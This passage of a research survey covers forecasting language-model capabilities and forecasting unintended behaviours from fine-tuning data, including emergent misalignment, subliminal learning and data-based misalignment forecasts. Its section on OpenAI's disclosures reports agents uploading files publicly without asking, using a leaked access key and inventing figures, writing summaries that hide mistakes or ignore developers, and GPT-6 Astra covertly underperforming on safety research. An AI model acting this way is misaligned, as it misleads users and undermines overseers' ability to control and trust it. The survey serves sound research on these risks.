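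The accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on how well the developer trains the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. A small model with poor settings has a higher loss than a well-tuned model of the same size, which distorts the curve. The researchers fitted curves to models of 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations they found a law that extrapolated poorly to the larger model, and with 256 the extrapolation was accurate.

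Small models need this long search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million weights. Four random tries would therefore include a good combination about 28% of the time at the smaller size and about 73% of the time at the larger one.

### Why scores can jump when the loss does not

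Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the answer is correct only if every step is correct. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy of each step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that gets half the steps right would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. A developer who looked only at final answers would see no improvement across several model sizes and then a rapid rise, even if the accuracy per step had improved steadily.

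GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition may be partly due to scoring an answer as correct only if every digit is right. If each answer had three digits, all equally hard, those scores would correspond to 43% and 93% per digit, a much more gradual rise for a 13-fold increase in model size.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

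Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these jumps are largely a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes their evidence. Many jumps disappeared when they scored the models with a metric that gives partial credit, or used better statistics. Most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, showed no jumps. Schaeffer and his colleagues also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing how to score them.

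The survey disputes much of this. It cites tasks that still improve discontinuously under the new metrics, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table. It also calls the criterion for a jump debatable. By its account, the gap between the highest and lowest scores had to be 100 times the median difference, so many fairly abrupt improvements would not qualify.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a smooth metric can improve when the ability has not. One disputed metric is the Brier score. For a multiple-choice question, it adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose each question has four options, each equally often correct. A model that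 always puts 100% on the first option scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, for an average of $\tfrac34 \times 2 = 1.5$. A model that always puts 25% on every option scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$, half as much, yet neither model has learned anything about the questions. The objection is sound, so a smooth curve through such scores could reflect better-calibrated guessing.

Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. In their experiments, some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

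A forecaster cares less about whether a score jumps than about whether anything measurable changes beforehand. In the ten-step example, someone who tracks the accuracy per step can foresee the jump. A threshold in the loss is harder to foresee, because a developer can forecast when a model will reach a given loss but can't know where the threshold is without having seen at least one model beyond it.

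### How often task scores follow a curve

The traditional forecast of a task score has two steps, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out: predict the loss from the computation, then predict the score from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the second step using 46 tasks from an earlier study. In the best case, the score $y$ follows a curve such as

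$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $x$ is the loss on text kept out of training. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved in this predictable way. On the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to extrapolate or showed no trend.

The details of an experiment also mattered. One research group found a clean curve on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, while another group, which used a different number of answer choices, found an irregular one. Measuring the loss on different text could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task. In one case the trend was missing only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it. The 39% therefore partly reflects how researchers ran these experiments, and Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods might raise it.

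Some newer results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a formula with two constants describes task accuracy well for models of up to 17 billion weights, provided the number of training tokens per weight stays fixed, which removes one source of irregularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a network to extend accuracy curves. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. This average can still include large errors on the few tasks where scores jump.

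### Forecasting from scores near zero

When every small model scores close to zero, almost any curve fits their scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and AIME, a mathematics contest. A standard curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-weight model would score almost 100%, but it scored 12%.

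Their solution is to make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, for instance the first 30%, and record how accuracy changes with the size of the hint, $H$. They then fit one formula to all the models and all the hints:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} \quad\text{with}\quad s = uC + vH + k,$$

where $C$ is now the logarithm of the computation or of the model's size, and $u$, $v$ and $k$ are the constants to fit. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The forecast for a large model is the value of the formula at $H = 0$.

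For example, let $C$ be the number of tenfold increases in computation over the smallest model, and let $s = C + 4H - 5$. Without hints, the smallest model scores 0.7% and a model with ten times the computation scores 1.8%, a difference too small to detect with a short test. When the hint is the whole solution, they score 27% and 50%, which makes the effect of computation obvious. The smallest model with a full hint scores the same as a model with 10,000 times the computation and no hint.

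With this method, the forecast for the Qwen2.5 model was off by 3 percentage points instead of 88. Across all the model families and tests in the study, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. For the Delphi models, van Adrichem and colleagues used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. They forecast the largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using models with at most a thousandth of that model's computation. Their forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while the standard curve's forecast was 13 points too low.

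The method needs correct worked solutions, which will be harder to supply for problems that challenge the strongest models. It also cannot be used for behaviour that has no correct answer to hint at.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and often the order of the examples. A number called the *random seed* fixes these choices, so a developer can repeat a run and change only the seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere.

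Suppose that in every training X-ray, a mark on the film agrees with the signs of disease. Write each as +1 or −1, and let the model's output be

$$w \cdot \text{mark} + (1-w)\cdot \text{disease}.$$

When the mark and the disease agree, the output is the same for every $w$, so the training data cannot determine $w$. One seed might lead to $w = 0.6$ and another to $w = 0.4$. Both models would get the same score on the standard test, then give opposite diagnoses for every later patient whose mark and disease disagree. A scaling law fitted to the standard test could forecast that score perfectly without predicting which model the developer will get.

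In language models, the seed can noticeably affect test scores. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the original run at each size of Delphi model, their forecasts were wrong by 10.2 points on average. Averaging over several seeds reduced this error to 3.3 points. A developer can repeat the small runs with different seeds but usually trains the large model only once, so its score still depends partly on the seed.

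Researchers disagree about how similar models' capabilities are when their losses match. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even with different designs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on tasks. The first result may hold well enough for comparing average scores on familiar benchmarks. But Held, Hall and colleagues point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) that a clean average trend can hide groups of text on which models perform very differently.

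### A forecast for November 2026

Outsiders rarely know how much computation a new commercial model used, but they can forecast scores by extending the trend in past scores over time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, and found that scores rose 14 points a year.

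Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model scored 174. That is almost exactly the upper limit of the interval and about six points above the line, or five months of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI had also just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about one point on average, enough to put the result on either side of the limit. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call the result "just one data point". It doesn't establish a faster trend, but it is a reason to watch for one in the next few models.

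A forecast based on scores from before reasoning models would have been off by 28 points. The index was then rising by about 6 points a year, and extending that line to November 2026 gives about 146. The error came from a change in how developers train models, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier scores.

A buyer with an accurate forecast of the index would still have much to learn about a model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

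## Recognising training that produces behaviour nobody intended

A model can score as forecast on every test and still learn behaviours that no test measures. Developers have traced several such behaviours to training chosen for another purpose, and in some cases a reviewer could have seen the warning signs in advance.

### A reward for playfulness

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

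The numbers didn't look alarming at the time, but an increase of 175% multiplies a rate by 2.75. After three such increases, a word that began in one answer in 10,000 would appear in about one in 480. A habit can therefore grow a lot before it is common enough to annoy anyone.

With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more creatures, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The instructions for one of them, "Nerdy", called for playful language. This personality gave only 2.5% of all responses but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Compared with the other 97.5% of responses, a mention was

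$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

times as frequent per response. A fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

The instructions explained part of the difference but not the growth from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training behind the personality. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half.

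Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but OpenAI found that mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The habit had spread beyond the personality, and OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could strengthen it. Playful answers earn the reward, and some of them mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training teaches the word directly, even without the reward. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

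The loop helps explain what happened after OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 used creature words more, even though it never offered the personality. GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data, and instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to suppress them.

The audit is a good investigation but not a controlled experiment, since OpenAI doesn't report training the same model again without the reward. It also doesn't establish which features of the answers raised their scores. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the other playful features, as Bharadwaj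 and colleagues did for flattery and jargon.

A reviewer could have run much of the audit before training. Without already suspecting goblins, they could have scored a large set of existing answers and listed the words that go with high scores on the same task, although "goblin" would have to occur often enough to show up. They could also have seen in advance that the model's answers were being reused. Comparing word counts in a new fine-tuning set with those in the previous one takes little work, and it would have caught the pigeons as well.

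### Broad harm from narrow data

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on data with a narrow flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. In response to prompts unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

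Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and with reinforcement learning on tasks where the model could cheat. Some have used individually harmless examples, such as statements of unpopular taste in music. A reviewer who read the insecure code would find the flaw, though they might not foresee its consequences, but they would find no harmful content in the musical opinions.

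One popular explanation is that the model changes character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes that language models learn many "personas", or types of people, from the text they train on, and that training on wrong answers in one area can bring out a bad one. Someone who knowingly hands over insecure code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so a model that imitates such a person would misbehave on other subjects too. In support of this, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for misaligned characters in the fine-tuned models, and could change how much the models misbehaved by strengthening or suppressing those features.

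*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the effect sound stranger than it is. The paper describes the effect as ordinary generalisation from the training data, strongest on prompts that the original model represents as similar to that data.

One experiment tested how much misalignment depends on the form of the training data by rewriting the same content in a different format. In one training example, a user asks what kind of music the model likes and gets the answer "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos." In the rewritten version, the user asks for a short program that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the program returns the same sentence. Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A persona with bad taste or bad medical judgement should presumably show in either format.

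Li and colleagues also looked for the single "misalignment direction" that earlier work had reported in hidden states across several datasets. They compared the directions in fine-tuned models on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Olmo, one of the models, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing its own direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

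These results are hard to reconcile with a single evil persona that every flawed dataset brings out. They don't rule out several personas, or one that fine-tuning ties to particular kinds of question. Li and colleagues also instructed unmodified models to act evil, and found almost no overall relationship between misbehaviour and similarity to the insecure code, with an average correlation of −0.08. This comparison is less convincing than they suggest, because the average combines strong correlations in opposite directions, −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Google's Gemma. The fine-tuned models were more consistent, with all four correlations between −0.64 and −0.86. The study trained models only by supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the account extends to reinforcement learning.

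The format result may be the most useful one for a reviewer. Flawed answers written as advice to a user deserve more suspicion than the same flaws in a program, because advice is more like the conversations the finished model will have.

### Measuring more than a single rate

The original test of emergent misalignment used eight questions. Another language model judged the answers, which were then summarised as a single percentage. Domingues and colleagues point out that this percentage can change with the questions, the judge or the cut-off scores, and that a model that has only become less capable may look malicious. Their benchmark, EMERGE, replaces the single percentage with separate measurements of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts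 and flattery. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour.

The benchmark compares each model before and after fine-tuning, and it leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. For example, it doesn't test whether a model fine-tuned on insecure code will write malware, since that is close to what the model learned. For 12 of the 13 training datasets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the effect.

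The misalignment rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Suppose that out of 100 coherent responses, 60 are refusals and 20 are bad. If the prompts ask for dangerous content, refusing is the right response, so refusals stay in the total and the rate is 20%. If the prompts test for invented facts, a refusal contains nothing to check, so EMERGE leaves refusals out and the rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

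Domingues and colleagues applied the benchmark to eight models and found that fine-tuned versions with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions could have very different profiles. This result agrees with earlier work in which training on insecure code led to control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. It also fits Li and colleagues' view that the outcome depends on the data, though a different persona for each dataset would explain it too.

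The profiles are somewhat uncertain because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once. They gave each control the same random seed as its misaligned counterpart, but another seed might have produced a different gap between the two. Repeating the runs with different seeds would show how much of a profile is due to the dataset rather than chance.

A model can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains a particular cue, because some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hide it. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on doubtful data should therefore test it with prompts that resemble that data, as well as with the unrelated prompts needed to measure how far the misbehaviour has spread.

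### Traits passed on through numbers

A reviewer can at least think about what musical opinions mean. In *subliminal learning*, a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely follows their method. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues sequences of numbers such as 378, 232, 489, 550. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Afterwards, the student often names the cat as its favourite animal.

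Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's hidden states by roughly the same list of numbers, $v$, whatever the input. To see how this could affect both animals and digits, suppose that $v$ acts just before the model chooses a token, and that the model scores each token $i$ with its own list of weights $u_i$. Adding $v$ then multiplies the odds of token $i$ over token $j$ by

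$$e^{(u_i-u_j)\cdot v}.$$

If the exponent is 2 for "cat" over "dog", the teacher's odds of outputting "cat" rather than "dog" become 7.4 times as high. If it is 0.1 for "87" over "12", the odds of "87" rise by about 11%. Filtering removes every mention of cats but leaves the slight preference for "87" and many others like it. The student can reproduce all these preferences at once by learning $v$, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, the shift towards cats would favour different numbers, so the teacher and student normally have to start from the same model for the preference to transfer.

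Blank and colleagues tested this by changing the teacher. The student picked up almost none of the trait when they kept the cat prompt but removed $v$ from the teacher's computation, and it did pick up the trait when they added $v$ without a cat prompt. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half the effect, so the vector accounts for much of the transfer but not necessarily all of it.

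Nobody could detect the preference for cats by reading the numbers, and automatic screening has limits too. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to the result, and found that they could not reliably filter out subliminal learning. In some cases, the tokens that a method ranked as least influential passed on the trait as well as randomly selected tokens did. A reviewer would do better to check where the data came from. The data is suspect if a model with the same starting point as the student wrote it, under instructions or after training whose effects the student should not inherit.

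### The dispute over adapters

How widely this warning applies depends on the method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A cheaper method called LoRA freezes the weights and trains a small *adapter* to correct them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's tables of weights, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the corrected table is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. The number $r$ is the adapter's *rank*. With $d = 4{,}000$, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million weights in this table, while an adapter of rank 8 has only 64,000 numbers to adjust.

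Nief and colleagues found that the trait transfers best at middling ranks. Transfer also depends on whether the test uses the same system prompt as the student's fine-tuning. The table shows how often students of a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves. The researchers used either the default prompt for Alibaba's Qwen, which identifies the model as Qwen, or a version that identifies it as ChatGPT.

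| Adapter rank | Qwen prompt in training and test | Qwen prompt in training, ChatGPT prompt in test | ChatGPT prompt in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 18.8% | 97.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 19.9% | 95.7% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 16.8% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 15.5% | 17.9% |

The middle column hardly varies with rank. Students trained with an empty prompt gave similar figures under the ChatGPT prompt, so 15% to 20% is probably the usual rate under that prompt. A tester who changed the prompt would have concluded that the student had learned nothing about wolves.

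The effect was concentrated at the parts of the prompt that training and testing shared. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else restored very little. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA and an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences in three models under full fine-tuning.

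In a November 2026 reply, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats, then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. On the prompt "My favorite animal.", the share of cat pictures rose by 9.9 percentage points with students trained using adapters and by 21.4 with fully fine-tuned students. Adapter rank also mattered less than Nief and colleagues had found. At rank 256, all 12 students still gave their teacher's favourite a higher probability than before training, and the increase was nearly as large as at rank 8.

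The result for full fine-tuning comes from two students and a single prompt, but its 95% confidence interval, 12.5 to 30.2 points, is well above zero. This shows that full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent the transfer. The two sides used different models and measures, and Amjith and colleagues trained on 100,000 sequences instead of 10,000. Blank and colleagues found that students could learn a teacher's vector under full fine-tuning, though more weakly and less consistently. More data might make that weak effect visible. Researchers could test this by varying only the amount of data.

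Students may also pick up something cruder than a preference. Amjith and colleagues trained other students on numbers from a teacher that was supposed to hate cats. These students mostly picked up the topic of cats rather than the dislike. When asked which animal they loved, they named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model.

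More elaborate behaviour can also pass from teacher to student through numbers. In Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues' *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on the teacher's numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, and students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

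The amount of transfer depended heavily on the set-up. One teacher learned to imitate a small random network that turns four numbers into four others. Its student learned part of this skill from unrelated text when the training data included the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, but learned only the answer format when the data included just the tokens the teacher output. All the students in *Beyond Owls* used adapters, so the results don't help settle the dispute about full fine-tuning, but they are relevant to the many customers of fine-tuning services that use adapters.

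A developer who has doubts about the data can also inspect the student before release. Amjith and colleagues compared each adapter's changes with the original model's representations of 12,688 English words. For all 30 students of animal- and colour-loving teachers, the trait was among the ten best matches, and for 24 it came first. When the teacher hated the trait, it was never among the first ten, and the top matches were words such as "coward" and "stressful". An auditor would learn from these words that something was wrong with the student, but not which trait was involved.

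### OpenAI's disclosures

Most of what outsiders know about unintended behaviour in commercial models comes from the companies themselves. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports of behaviour from the previous six months.

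The easiest of the six incidents to explain involved a fault in the agents' workspace. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, agents working together on a spreadsheet couldn't open one another's files, so they uploaded the spreadsheet to a public service to share it. A reviewer who had tried the task by hand would probably have noticed that sharing files didn't work. OpenAI repaired the system and later switched off live internet access during training.

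Two other cases also began with an obstacle. One agent had worked out an answer with code but had no online source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user. Another model was looking for revenue figures and used an access key that someone had left in public code. The key worked, but the model still couldn't get the figures and eventually made them up. In a fourth case, models in training used an internal file store to read notes from separate runs. Developers normally assume that such runs are independent, so shared notes could make the results misleading.

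The remaining two cases concerned the summaries that agents write to continue a long task. Some summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during that model's training and in 0.27% during the training of GPT-6 Astra. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote 27 summaries with instructions unrelated to the task, including one to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI saw no obvious gain in reward from these unrelated instructions, so an audit like the one that exposed the goblins might have found nothing.

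OpenAI warns against treating the six cases as a measure of how often its models misbehave. In ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su welcomes the framework but notes that the process is still internal and voluntary, so outsiders can't check what OpenAI left out. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done weaker work on safety research. The model completed 10% of the graded items when coding tasks mentioned safety and 16% when matched tasks mentioned capabilities. OpenAI said it had not found the exact cause.

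## Forecasting unintended behaviour from the training data

A developer who distrusts a fine-tuning set can train a copy of the model on it and test the result. This is the most reliable method, but it takes computing time and creates the model the developer was worried about. In 2026, several research groups published methods for forecasting the result before training, using the data and the original model.

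### Forerunners

Older methods mostly work backwards from a finished model to its data. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, name *influence functions* as an early example, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Suppose a developer gives training example $z_i$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$. The model's error on a test example then changes by about

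$$-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i).$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the error on example $z$ responds to a small change in each of the model's weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error as the weights change. If the test example is a prompt with a harmful answer, a negative result means that $z_i$ made the harmful answer more likely. Computing these quantities requires the trained model, so the method can help explain a behaviour but can't predict it before training.

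In 2022, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced *datamodels*, which forecast how a model will respond to one chosen test input based on which examples it was trained on. The researchers train many models on random subsets of a dataset and fit a number $\theta_i$ to each example, so that $\theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i$ predicts the response of a model trained on subset $S$. These forecasts cover only new subsets of the same data, so a developer with a new dataset needs evidence that carries over from other datasets or comes from the original model.

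### Reading the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as flattery and resisting shutdown. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common.

Ten of the datasets contain subtle flaws that an automated safety monitor didn't flag. In one, the assistant answers finance questions with confident forecasts that nobody could justify. Six contain only sound answers on subjects such as astronomy. The remaining 16 datasets come from two real training collections, and most of the 16 have flawed examples mixed in.

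To find the correct answers to their questions, the researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them for each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question 20 times. Each question has four options, one of which is misaligned. In a question about flattery, for example, a user calls it bold and smart to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option agrees enthusiastically. A failure counts as having emerged if the model chooses misaligned options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase is larger than training on sound answers usually causes.

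Seventeen leading language models forecast poorly when the researchers simply showed them 100 training examples and asked, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. The models being fine-tuned did no better at forecasting their own behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.448, although they were weaker models in general.

Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by fitting a small formula to the results of past fine-tuning and using language models only to read the data. An AI agent first searches the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second language model uses the report to give a score, $\gamma$, from 0 to 100, for how coherently the data push a model towards the failure in question. The highest $\gamma$ across all the failure modes, $B$, measures the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour. The other two signals don't depend on the dataset. $\alpha$ is how often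 the failure emerged in past fine-tuning runs, and $b$ is how often the original model already chose the misaligned options.

After rescaling each signal to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the researchers fitted this formula for the probability $p$ that the failure will emerge:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha + 2.40\,B - 0.50\,\gamma - 0.19\,b.$$

If all four signals are average, $p$ is 12%. It rises to 48% if $B$ and $\gamma$ are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if the failure is also one standard deviation more common than average.

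The variable $\gamma$ is a suppressor. It has a correlation of 0.97 with $B$, and the formula uses it only to correct $B$ slightly, so its negative weight does not imply that data aimed at a particular failure are less likely to cause it. Dropping $\gamma$ left the accuracy almost unchanged.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers tested the formula on the five most capable models and on datasets they had not used to fit it. The failure emerged in 95 of these 426 cases, or 22.3%. The forecaster's AUROC was 0.801 and its Brier score was 0.134. Someone who forecast 22.3% every time would have had a Brier score of

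$$0.223 \times 0.777^2 + 0.777 \times 0.223^2 \approx 0.173.$$

Nobody would know that rate beforehand, but always forecasting 24.6%, the rate in the cases used for fitting, would have scored almost the same. The forecaster's error was therefore about 23% lower than that of a forecast based only on how common failures are. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in its prompt, ranked the cases nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast, so fitting the formula mainly helped turn a good ranking into sensible probabilities.

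On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate for both outcomes, it would catch about 66 of the 95 failures and raise about 100 false alarms in the other 331 cases. A developer could use such warnings to decide what to test first, but not which datasets to throw away.

Much of the advantage over the language models came from information about which failures are common. A version that used only $\alpha$ and $b$, without the dataset, had an AUROC of 0.736, higher than any of the 17 models asked directly. Using the dataset matters more when a developer wants to compare datasets for their risk of one particular failure, where it raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80.

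The test is also smaller than it looks, because the 426 cases come from only 27 fine-tuned models and nine datasets. When Chen and colleagues tried 200 other random splits of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

A larger doubt is that a model that picks a flattering answer to a multiple-choice question may not flatter anyone in conversation. Some of the increases that counted as failures were also below one percentage point. To test whether the forecasts were useful in practice, the researchers used them to filter 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public training collection. On the multiple-choice test, models trained on the filtered data never gained more misalignment than models trained on data filtered without the forecasts, and usually gained less. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

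An automated auditor also held conversations with versions of GPT-4.1. The score it gave them for concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all the data, but the error bars overlapped, so it is still unclear whether the filtering improves behaviour in open conversation.

### Adding the data to the original model

Reading works only if the flaw is visible to the reader, and the number sequences used in subliminal learning have no visible flaw. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, look for such traits in the original model's hidden states. They run the model on each of the $n$ training examples, record the hidden state at the last token in every layer, and average the results. For layer $l$ the average is

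$$\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}.$$

They then ask the original model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of the average to its hidden state $a^{(l)}$ in every layer:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + c\,\bar h^{(l)}.$$

The forecast is the share of the resulting answers that show the behaviour. Adding the average is meant to imitate fine-tuning, in line with Blank and colleagues' account of subliminal learning. But Wang and colleagues don't subtract an average for ordinary data, so most of what they add may be common to any text of the same kind.

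The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named each favourite. In every case the training data came from a model with that preference, and the researchers had removed anything that seemed related to it.

| Preference | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
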